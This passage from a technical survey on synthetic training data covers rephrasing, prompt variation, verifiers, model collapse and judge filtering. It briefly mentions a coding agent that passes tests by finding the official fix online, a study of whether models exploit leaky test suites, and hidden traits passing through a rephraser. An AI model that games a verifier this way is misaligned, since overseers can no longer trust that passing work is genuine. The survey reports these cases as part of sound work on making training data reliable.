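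A source document supplies content, so a detail such as an obscure village festival can reach the student even if the rephraser would never have mentioned it unprompted. But the rephraser still produces the wording, so its most frequent phrases and sentence patterns spread across the whole corpus. It can also introduce errors, such as changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" or attaching a date to the wrong event. *BeyondWeb* gives benchmark scores but no error rate for the rewritten pages, and a benchmark average could easily hide such mistakes. The experiment with the tiger-loving Llama model showed that hidden traits can also pass through a rephraser.

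To limit the damage, the developer should keep the original pages in the training mix and check names, numbers and qualifications in a sample of rewrites against the source. Later rounds should rephrase the original page rather than an earlier rewrite, because errors otherwise build up, as in any self-consuming loop.

### Varying the instructions

When there are too few source documents, the developer can ask for different things from each one. A template might combine eight formats, five levels of difficulty and six kinds of reader, which gives 240 prompts per document. (Many combinations will be silly, and some will produce nearly the same text.)

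Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, tried this with German statutes. In their plain version, GPT-4 received a section of law and a general request for questions and answers. In the graded version, the prompts specified four levels:

1. What does the section mean, and when does it apply?
2. How might a client ask about it, without naming the law?
3. How does it apply to a short invented case?
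4. What follows from two or more sections together?

The plain prompt typically turned the section on inheriting possession into a question about which provision applies. The third level turned it into a case in which an acquaintance takes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives.

Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each dataset and tested them on open questions, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The "web documents" questions are about legal texts from the internet, and the "civil code" questions use sections kept out of training.

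| Model and test | Before training | Plain prompt | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, web documents | 43.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Llama, civil code | 39.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma, web documents | 38.7% | 41.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemma, civil code | 36.8% | 46.6% | 76.4% |

The plain data made Llama worse, but a second model filtered only the graded data, removing about a quarter of the 31,777 candidates because they were unsupported, unanswerable or repetitive. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from varied questions and how much from filtering. The fourth level probably contributed little, since it supplied only 441 of the 23,905 remaining examples.

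Personas work similarly. The prompt describes an invented writer or user, such as a retired nurse in a small town, and asks for text from that person's point of view. Ge and colleagues proposed a collection of a billion such descriptions in 2024. Generation takes hardly more compute than with an ordinary prompt, but Greenstein and colleagues point out that somebody has to adapt a fixed collection to each new subject.

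A persona may also add less variety than it appears to. Greenstein and colleagues give five requests for the salary of a software engineer in Melbourne, including a plain ten-word question and a 42-word one from a city planner studying the local economy. All five should lead to the same function call. They help teach a model to understand different speakers, but they teach it nothing about other jobs or cities.

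### Decoding settings and lists of answers

Raising the temperature makes the output more varied without extra computation. At temperature T, the program replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. If dollars have a probability of 80% and Norwegian kroner 0.1%, dollars are 800 times as likely as kroner at T = 1 and about 86 times as likely at T = 1.5. Kroner are still rare, and spelling mistakes and false statements that started at 0.1% become more likely by the same factor as kroner.

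Min-p sampling is meant to keep such junk out by dropping every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.5% when the top token has a probability of 10%, which leaves plenty of choice. When the top token has 80%, the cut-off is 4%, which rules out kroner even if the temperature is first raised to 1.5. Min-p can therefore make a high temperature safer where the model is unsure, but it does little where the model keeps making the same confident choice. Its benefits are also disputed. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a critique by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

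Tripto and colleagues varied temperature and other sampling settings for a single model that wrote YouTube comments. They describe the gains in variety as marginal and statistically insignificant.

Verbalized sampling instead changes the prompt to ask for several answers and a probability for each. For example, the developer asks for five jokes about coffee, then picks among them according to their stated probabilities. The model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, and it has to produce a range of answers rather than its single most likely one. For a training set, the developer can keep all five.

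The benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come mostly from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on questions with many valid answers and measured the share each model found when allowed up to 100 answers. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, Llama 8B found 89.3% and GPT-4o found 77.6%. With a plain request to list all the answers, they found 92.4% and 92.8%. Adding probabilities to that plain request raised Llama's result to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%.

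Lists suit short items, such as topics, names or problem ideas. For longer texts, a developer could ask for 50 outlines in one prompt and then have the model write each text separately. This requires one extra call per 50 texts.

A developer can also retrain the generator so that its outputs vary more. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model answer in different ways depending on a special token in the prompt. Retraining takes much more work than writing a new prompt and requires access to the model's weights.

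### Using several generators

Different models have different favourites, so mixing their output adds variety, but a simple calculation shows that the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose K models each write an equal share of the data, and texts from two different models are on average further apart than two texts from the same model. Two texts picked at random come from the same model with a probability of 1/K. The average distance between texts is then

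distance between models − (distance between models − distance within a model)/K

Using two models instead of one closes half of the gap, five models close 80% of it and fifteen close 93%. Tripto and colleagues also found that variety rose sharply when they first added models, then rose less with each addition. Models from the same company wrote more similar comments than models from different companies, so a second model adds more variety if it comes from a different company.

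Their main experiment compared this with varying the instructions. They drew on 35 models from nine providers, with about 15 models per video in the mixed versions. In some versions, each prompt also named an aspect of the discussion, such as technical comparisons in a phone review. On variety of meaning and of language, the order from most to least varied was:

1. Human comments
2. One or several models with aspects (about equal)
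3. Several models without aspects
4. One model without aspects

Telling one model what to write about did more for content than adding other models. Using several models worked better for tone, which included emotion, humour and sarcasm. Mixing models without aspects gave the most varied tones of any generated set, but the mix of tones was less like the human mix than when aspects were used.

The aspects came from clusters of the real comments on each video, which gave the models a hint about what people had said. In a smaller test on newer videos, a language model proposed the aspects from the video alone, and the gap between human and generated comments stayed about the same.

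Using several generators means more software to maintain and several sets of licence terms to follow. Each additional generator is also another teacher, so its base model needs the same ancestry check as the first.

### Generating in rounds

All of these techniques produce new examples without checking what the dataset already contains. Greenstein and colleagues do check. For each function call, their program generates a matching user request as follows:

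1. It shows a model up to ten existing requests and asks for five that differ from them.
2. A judge rejects candidates that don't fit the function call.
3. The program adds each remaining candidate to the dataset on a trial basis and calculates how much it would raise each of eight variety measures.
4. It ranks the candidates on each measure and combines the ranks, because the scores have different scales.
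5. A language model turns the rankings and the judge's objections into advice for the next round.

After five rounds, the program keeps the best of the 25 candidates. It uses a method that takes less compute for values such as cities and currencies. The model lists 25 possibilities, and the program picks five at random and keeps the one that adds most to the variety of values chosen so far.

Greenstein and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds help by comparing 90 requests from their full procedure with 90 from a single-round version. The full procedure scored significantly higher on nine of 12 measures. The average distance from a request to its nearest neighbour in meaning rose from 0.590 to 0.670. The Vendi score, a rough estimate of how many distinct items a set contains, rose from 56.1 to 62.9. Compression, repeated words and differences in sentence structure did not change significantly.

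The improvement is moderate, and the procedure directly optimised eight of the 12 measures. The 90 multi-round requests also came from a dataset of 1,793, so the program had chosen them to differ from many more examples than it had for the single-round requests. Nobody trained a model on the two versions, so we don't know whether the extra rounds would help a student model.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. Each request in the dataset requires 25 candidates, a verdict on each and several calls for advice, and the measures take longer to calculate as the dataset grows. Greenstein and colleagues stopped at about 1,800 examples partly for this reason. Pushing for variety can also produce nonsense. When the team varied the values for every function in requests that needed several functions, implausible combinations became too common, so they went back to varying one function per request.

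### Which variety helps the student

The complete dataset from Greenstein and colleagues varies both the wording of requests and the values in them. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on equally large samples of it and of two earlier datasets, ToolACE and APIGen. On a public benchmark of function calls, the model trained on the varied data scored 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen. It was slightly worse at recognising requests that called for no function, scoring 92.9%, compared with 95.4% for ToolACE and 97.5% for APIGen.

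This result doesn't show whether wording or content made the difference, since both changed at once. The new dataset also included similar-looking functions that the model had to learn not to call, which may explain part of its advantage.

In another case, variety made almost no difference. Tripto and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise emotions in comments, using either human comments or one of four kinds of generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier scored 0.64 with the human data and between 0.62 and 0.64 with the generated sets, which clearly differed in variety. The task may not need much variety because it has seven broad categories.

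The best evidence that one kind of variety helps on its own is DatologyAI's test with rephrased pages, in which the student improved even though the source content stayed the same. But turning an article into questions and answers changes the task the student is trained on as well as the wording, and the benchmarks consist largely of questions. So the result is stronger evidence for using new formats than for swapping words for synonyms. None of these experiments varied content while holding wording and quality fixed.

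A developer can test whether the number of facts or the number of question formats matters more for its own task by training student models on four small datasets of equal size. Two datasets cover 200 facts and two cover 2,000. In each pair, one dataset uses a single question format and the other uses ten. If the models trained on 2,000 facts do much better on held-out human questions, the developer should spend its money on finding more source documents. If the number of formats matters more, better prompts will be a cheaper way to improve the data.

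## Checking generated data with external verifiers

Variety doesn't help much if too many of the examples are wrong. In code, in mathematics and in parts of other fields, a developer can separate good answers from bad ones without reading them all, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Developers build this into training as a cycle:

1. Generate: the current model writes one or more answers to each problem in a large collection.
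2. Verify: a check outside the model accepts or rejects each answer.
3. Retrain: the developer trains the next model on the accepted answers, then repeats the cycle with that model.

In an unfiltered self-consuming loop, each model is trained only on the previous model's output. An external verifier adds outside information by selecting which outputs to keep. How much this helps depends on the verifier's errors and on which problems still have answers after filtering.

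### What a pass certifies

| Verifier | What a pass shows | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code gave the expected output on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and often speed and security |
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference answer | The reasoning, and errors in the reference |
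| Retrieval against a source | A passage in the source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the text leaves out |
| A stronger model | The stronger model agrees | Mistakes that both models make |

A unit test is a short program that runs the generated code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Lean, the best-known proof checker, is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. It is the strictest verifier in the table, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement. If the translation of a word problem leaves out the condition that n is positive, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

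Answer matching works on ordinary written solutions, though a matcher that compares text literally will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Retrieval suits rephrased pages and questions about a known document. But a summary of a drug trial can pass this check while omitting every side effect, because the source supports each sentence in the summary.

*CodeScaler* (2026) describes three ways of supplying the tests. The DeepCoder training set includes a programming problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution passes them all. For KodCode, GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. For rStar-Coder, QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program ran them on at least 50 inputs. If most of the solutions gave identical outputs on every input, those outputs became the answer key. This method needs no human answer, but if most of the 16 solutions are based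 on the same misreading of the problem, that error ends up in the key.

For repairs to larger codebases, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) requires each test suite to fail on the buggy version and pass on the repaired one. A suite that passed on both would accept a model that changed nothing.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose 40% of the generated samples are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 380 correct ones and 60 wrong ones. So it accepts 44% of the samples, and about 86% of those are correct.

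| Correct before the check | Correct samples accepted | Wrong samples accepted | Samples kept | Correct after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 10% | 44% | 86% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 40% | 95% | 40% | 62% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 6% | 83% |

If a verifier rejects correct samples, the developer mostly has to generate more. Accepting wrong samples does more damage. When the verifier accepts 40% of the wrong samples instead of 10%, nearly four in ten of the surviving samples are wrong, and generating a larger batch does not reduce that share.

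The same verifier also does much worse on hard problems. If the model is right only 5% of the time, two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Repeated attempts don't fix this, because a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent attempts at a problem the model can't solve.

### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out a threshold for a simple case. The task has two possible labels, the model is a linear classifier, and synthetic data is unlimited. Let p be the share of labels that the generator gets wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct example and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. The breakdown point is

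p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The retrained classifier matches the best possible one if p is below p*, but learns the opposite of the right label every time if p is above p*.

The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With unlimited data, the model learns from whichever group is the majority. The breakdown point is 0.5 without a verifier and 0.905 with the verifier in the first row of the table, so in this idealised setting that verifier could make training succeed even if the generator is wrong 90% of the time.

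With limited data the change is gradual, and more data isn't always better. In one simulation, a model trained on about 10,000 examples from a weak verifier did better than one trained on more.

Feng and colleagues then tried a harder task, training a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of the test matrices. When the model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities didn't reliably identify its good answers.

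The researchers next trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. Their verifier accepted every answer within 1% of the truth and a chosen fraction of the others. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a worse model than the first, while perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy.

The new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, when the verifier was accepting roughly 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues say this p* is close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. That seems generous, because the generator's accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 80%. Only about a third of the accepted examples were correct at that point, so the majority rule doesn't apply here. A likely reason is that many wrong answers were near misses (66.9% of the generator's answers were within 2% of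 the truth), and a model can still learn something from a near miss, unlike from a wrong yes-or-no label.

In their last experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They measured quality with Rouge-1, which counts the words that a generated summary shares with the human one. A model retrained on the 12.5% of generated summaries with the highest scores beat a model trained on all the human summaries.

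The verifier compared each generated summary with the human one, so a developer would already need the human summaries to copy this method. The researchers also used the same measure to select the training data and to test the result.

Two selection methods did not use the human summaries. In the first, the researchers kept the generator's summaries that were most predictable to a fine-tuned Llama-3. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but the retrained model did about as well as with random selection, so a better writer isn't necessarily a better verifier. In the second, the generator, Llama-2, selected from its own summaries in the same way, and the retrained model beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favoured examples that are easy to learn, and that articles outside the generator's training set added new information. A developer can test a verifier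 in advance by measuring φ and ψ on a few hundred answers of known quality.

### Where repeated filtering leads

The experiments above used one round of filtering and retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds with a verifier whose knowledge is slightly inaccurate.

Their theory uses linear regression, where the true weights are θ* and each label y is xᵀθ* plus noise. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts a generated example if

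|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the gap between the generated label and the label the verifier's weights imply, and the right side is the largest gap the verifier accepts. The radius r allows for uncertainty about the true weights, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The developer sees only whether each example passed, and trains every later model only on the newest accepted examples.

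The first model learned from a small real sample, so its estimate is off by a random amount and its synthetic labels scatter around the wrong value. The verifier rejects more of the labels on the side away from θ_c, which pulls the average of the remaining labels towards θ_c. This reduces the next model's random error, or variance, but adds bias if θ_c differs from θ*. The first round therefore helps if the verifier is accurate enough and accepts enough examples.

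As a one-dimensional example, suppose the model estimates an average whose true value is 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the verifier's centre is 10.2, and the first model's estimate is 9.60. With σ_c = 0.8, a strict verifier (r = 0.2) accepts values from 9.2 to 11.2, and a loose one (r = 1.2) accepts values from 8.2 to 12.2. If the batches are very large, the estimates change as follows.

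| Round | Strict verifier | Loose verifier | No verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.60 | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| 1 | 10.03 | 9.75 | 9.60 |
| 2 | 10.15 | 9.86 | 9.60 |
| 3 | 10.19 | 9.94 | 9.60 |
| 4 | 10.20 | 10.00 | 9.60 |
| Limit | 10.20 | 10.20 | 9.60 |

Both verifiers take the model past the true value to 10.20, but the strict one gets there sooner. Yi and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to θ_c, and r changes only the speed. In the example, the final error is still half the original. If the verifier's centre had been 11, repeated filtering would have made the model worse than it was at the start.

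The best time to stop is partway through the rounds, and a developer can find it only with held-out data that the verifier didn't select. The theorem also assumes that the developer uses no real data after training the first model. Adding fresh human examples in every round should move the estimate back towards the truth, as it does in Turgeman and Tirer's loop.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on images by training a variational autoencoder on 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds of retraining, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower distance is better. The best retrained model scored 21.17, and a model trained on 60,000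 real digits scored 17.56. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

The strongest verifier was trained on those 60,000 digits, so the generator got information from far more than 500 images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images helped less, and some runs stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement.

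A second measure, of how well the model accounts for real test images (lower is better), improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even though the digits kept getting sharper. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real digits. Yi and colleagues attribute the worsening to the verifier, which checked for realism and rejected too many of the digits that are harder to generate.

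They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. They first fine-tuned it on 12.5% of the XSUM dataset. In each round it summarised the training articles, and they retrained it on the 12.5% of summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores. Test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around the starting level, so the verifier improved the model here, but there was no collapse to prevent. The verifier also relied on the human summaries, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

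### Why a perfect verifier may not help

Even an unbiased verifier can give disappointing results. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) assume a verifier that has the right answer to every question and accepts any generated answer within a distance δ of it. They draw the questions at random, so the verifier selects questions as well as answers.

Each generated answer is the model's prediction plus random noise of size σ̃, which is roughly analogous to temperature in a language model. If the noise is small, the model gives almost the same answer to a question every time. The only questions that survive verification are those it already answers well, so retraining on them improves it little. Sheen and Zhou show that in this case the error inherited from the original model stays about the same, however many samples the developer generates.

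If the generation noise σ̃ is larger than the tolerance δ, the model sometimes gives a good answer to a question it usually gets wrong, and the verifier keeps that answer. When all the weights are retrained, the inherited error shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ̃)⁴, so halving that ratio cuts it to about a sixteenth. But more noise also leaves fewer accepted samples and adds error of its own, so an intermediate noise level works best.

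Many developers save computation by fine-tuning only some of a model's weights. The frozen weights keep their errors and influence which samples pass the verifier. Sheen and Zhou find that, under some conditions, making the verifier stricter improves such a model up to a point and then makes it worse.

The researchers tested this on real data, using pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. A linear model trained on 2,048 pairs generated noisy ratings for 32,000 more pairs, some of them repeats. The verifier accepted a rating if it was within a set tolerance of the human one. They tried 11 tolerances between 0.04 and 3.8 points, and an intermediate one gave the lowest test error, whether they retrained all the weights or half of them.

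But when they fixed the number of accepted samples at 3,048, a tight tolerance with intermediate noise did best. This suggests that strict filtering failed in the first test largely because it left too little data, although errors in the human ratings may also have contributed. A developer with a reliable verifier should probably generate more answers before loosening the standard.

### Results in code and formal mathematics

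In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on 70,000 synthetic programming solutions and the same number of public ones. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic solutions and the tests. The researchers compared three ways of writing tests and kept only solutions that passed every test. Scores are the average share of benchmark problems the model solved on its first attempt.

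- Tests written from the problem description alone were the starting point.
- Tests written with a candidate solution in view, and aimed at unusual inputs, raised the score by 3 points.
- Tests written to make at least one of several candidate solutions fail added another point, for a total of 7 points above the base model.

Gureja and colleagues compared training on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and the model trained on correct solutions scored 3 points higher. This useful but modest gain suggests that models still learn a good deal about programming from faulty code. Gureja and colleagues also cite work by Guha and colleagues in which filtering with model-written tests made no difference.

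In 2024, Xin and colleagues described DeepSeek-Prover, an early large project in formal mathematics. They translated competition problems into Lean, had a model attempt the proofs, kept those that Lean accepted, and retrained the model to attempt more. The dataset had 8 million formal statements with proofs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it proved 46.3% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test, with 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4.

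The main risk in such a project is mistranslation, since Lean can't check whether a statement is faithful to the original. Xin and colleagues caught some bad translations by trying to prove a contradiction from each statement's assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are inconsistent and any conclusion would follow from them. Subtler mistranslations need a different check, such as translating the statement back into English and comparing it with the original problem.

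### Tests that pass wrong code

A weak test suite misses the same errors every time. If no test includes an empty list, every program that crashes on empty lists can pass, and the error becomes a regular part of the training data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public code benchmarks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

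Zhang measured how this affects reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the ones that pass the tests more likely. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass a larger set of about 105 per task.

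The weak tests accepted 2,821 solutions that failed the larger set of tests. About 48% of these contained real bugs. The rest either failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests, or couldn't be confirmed as wrong. On new problems, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and the statistical analysis indicated that a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of wrong solutions didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of errors. Zhang concludes that training probably selected mistakes the model already made, and finds no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests.

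That is reassuring only for small models and short runs. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate. Systematic false acceptances caused anything from stalled improvement to collapse, while random ones did not.

Zhang's method for finding weak tests takes little enough compute to use before training. A developer has the untrained model write 16 solutions per task and runs them through both the ordinary tests and a larger set. If many solutions to a task pass the ordinary tests but fail the larger set, that task needs better tests. In the experiment, this audit predicted well which tasks' tests would accept wrong code during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

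Adding tests can make filtering worse, though. In a diagnostic on 50 problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found two where the additional generated tests rejected many correct solutions without catching any more wrong ones. Removing tests that often time out can restore the correct solutions but may also readmit some wrong ones. Every new test is therefore worth running on solutions already known to be right or wrong before it is used as a filter.

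A capable model may also pass a test without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of a coding agent that finds the official fix on the internet. Blocking network access and keeping the tests out of the agent's reach prevent the simplest of these tricks.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. An answer matcher would accept this solution, and a model trained on it might cross out the sixes in 26/63 and get 2/3, which is wrong.

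Multiple-choice questions make it common for a model to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a set of hard questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get 32.5% right, and 69% of those answers will be lucky guesses with invented reasoning attached. The matcher is correct to accept these final answers, so measuring its error rate on them won't reveal the problem.

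Developers can reduce lucky answers by asking for a number or an expression instead of a multiple-choice answer. They can also change the numbers in a problem, apply the same method again and check whether the new answer is right. Crossing out digits, for example, fails this test almost at once. Software can check individual calculations within a solution, and for some problems developers can also ask for a Lean proof. Someone who can follow the argument should also review a sample of accepted solutions, with extra attention to problems that the model rarely gets right, because lucky answers make up a larger share of the accepted solutions there.

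### Hard problems that disappear

Gureja and colleagues also varied the number of tests a solution had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring three or four made it worse. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems, according to difficulty ratings from another language model.

Faulty tests can explain this. If each model-written test is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a correct solution passes two tests 81% of the time and four tests 66% of the time. The model probably writes more faulty tests for hard problems, and if 30% of those are wrong, the figures fall to 49% and 24%. Each added test then removes a larger share of the difficult examples than of the easy ones.

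Losing hard problems makes the trained model worse. In a separate comparison with training sets of equal size, Gureja and colleagues found that a model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems. In both sets, solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Lowering the pass mark can recover some of the hard problems. Accepting solutions that passed at least 70% of the tests improved the model when the tests were more thorough, but harmed it with the simplest tests, which let in too much bad code. A developer should improve the tests first, then try a lower pass mark.

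The acceptance rate for each level of difficulty is also worth recording. If hard problems are disappearing from the accepted data, the developer can set a minimum share for them and generate more attempts at a higher temperature, as Sheen and Zhou's results would suggest. The extra answers need a stricter check against false acceptances, because a weak verifier does worst on hard problems.

### Fields with no verifier

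No program can certify that an essay is good, that an account of a political dispute is fair or that advice to a grieving person is wise, but software can check parts of such texts. It can compare quotations with their sources, recalculate sums, confirm that cited documents exist and run any code in a tutorial. A history essay that passes these checks may still be poorly argued, so the provenance record should list the checks it passed instead of a single label such as "verified".

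Heavy use of verifiers can also shift a training set towards the subjects they cover. Suppose a developer starts with equal amounts of maths and history, then triples the maths because Lean makes it safe to generate. History falls from half of the data to a quarter, though nobody intended to make it less important. Fixing each subject's share in advance prevents this.

Developers can use language models to judge the quality of the remaining text, or have experts label a small sample of it. If neither method is reliable for a subject, most of the data on that subject should be human writing, and developers should add generated text only as long as it improves results on held-out human examples.

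## Filtering with language-model judges without losing variety

Developers use language-model judges in two main ways to filter text that no program can check. Some have the judge score every sample, then keep those above a threshold. Others have it compare several answers to the same prompt, then keep the one it ranks highest.

In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers dropped every pair that scored below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. The judge gave 69% of all pairs a 10, so a developer can learn more about how strict a filter is from the share of samples it rejects than from the cut-off score. *Less is More* (2025) points out that choosing the threshold is itself a design problem.

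Judge filtering often improves the student. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a model that answers questions about images scored 63.3% on one benchmark after training with filtered synthetic examples and 58.8% with unfiltered ones. On another benchmark the gap was only 0.8 points. Greenstein and colleagues found that roughly 20% to 50% of the raw output at individual stages of their pipeline was unusable until they tightened the judges and filters. They saw no point in training a model without the filters, so their work doesn't show how much the filters reduced variety.

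### What judges prefer

Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters compare summaries of 100 news articles in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average preference for their own summaries was 0.26 and 0.24 higher than for those from other sources. Their preference for model-written summaries over human ones was much stronger, at 0.56 and 0.62. Some of this stronger preference may be justified, since the human summaries could have been worse.

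Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier work linking self-preference to low perplexity, meaning judges tend to give higher scores to text that is predictable to them. Human writing is the least predictable to these models, so an unusual but good turn of phrase may lower a sample's score.

Fine-tuning the judges on human answers reduced both preferences. They nearly disappeared in the small judge, while the large one still preferred model-written summaries by 0.50. But the small judge now chose each source about half the time, so it may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones.

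Judges' verdicts also depend on things unrelated to the text, such as the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less sensitive to order. Even so, one strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, but it doesn't correct a judge's preference for a style.

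A preference for tidy structure is harder to separate from a preference for quality. When Tripto and colleagues ran human and generated YouTube comments through standard filters for pretraining data, the filters favoured structured, knowledge-rich text over social conversation. A language-model judge told to reward clear and useful writing could easily do the same.

### How a mild preference compounds

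Suppose a model writes in two styles, each half of the time, and the judge passes 80% of texts in one style and 60% in the other. The favoured style then makes up 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the texts that pass. If each new model reproduces the split in its training data and the judge's pass rates stay the same, the ratio of the favoured style to the other grows by a factor of 4/3 every round. The table shows the favoured style's share of the training data, with and without fresh human text that is evenly split between the styles and bypasses the judge.

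| Round | No human text | 10% human text | 50% human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 81% | 73% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 81% | 57% |
| Limit | 100% | 83% | 57% |

Human text stops the drift toward the judge's favoured style but doesn't reverse it. The human text also has to bypass the filter. If the judge applied the same pass rates to the human half, the favoured style would settle near 64% instead of 57%. A judge that prefers model-written text would also reject more of the human samples in a mixed pool, which would lower the human share.

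The example assumes that each new model still writes failing texts at the old rates. If the judge were perfectly consistent and the model learned to write only texts that pass, the judge would reject nothing after the first round, and the split would stay at 57% to 43%. Real judges and models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Repeated selection by a reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed the general case of repeatedly training on selected model outputs. In each round, the current model generates K candidates, and a person or judge picks one. The probability of picking candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how strongly the selector prefers x. The next model trains only on the picks.

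If K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and rescales the results to add up to one. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), so a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes an output about 148 times as likely, relative to its rival, after 50 rounds. For any K of 2 or more, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. In the end only the outputs with the highest reward remain, and the variance is zero.

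The proof assumes that the reward never changes and has an upper limit, and that the first model gives some probability to outputs at that limit. It also assumes that each new model copies the selected distribution exactly, with no sampling or training errors. Under these conditions, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so variety survives among texts that the judge gives the same top score.

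Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. When they rewarded images for looking like aeroplanes, the model eventually made almost nothing else. Their other test is more worrying for a developer who filters on "quality". They rewarded images that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class, and the class proportions still grew steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

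Ferbach and colleagues prove that when human data is mixed in, the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data, while the model stays within a fixed distance of that data. Their guarantee requires the synthetic share to be below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates the selector chooses from. The limit is half for two candidates and a quarter for four, so harsher selection needs more human data. In their test with one third synthetic images, the classes stayed roughly even.

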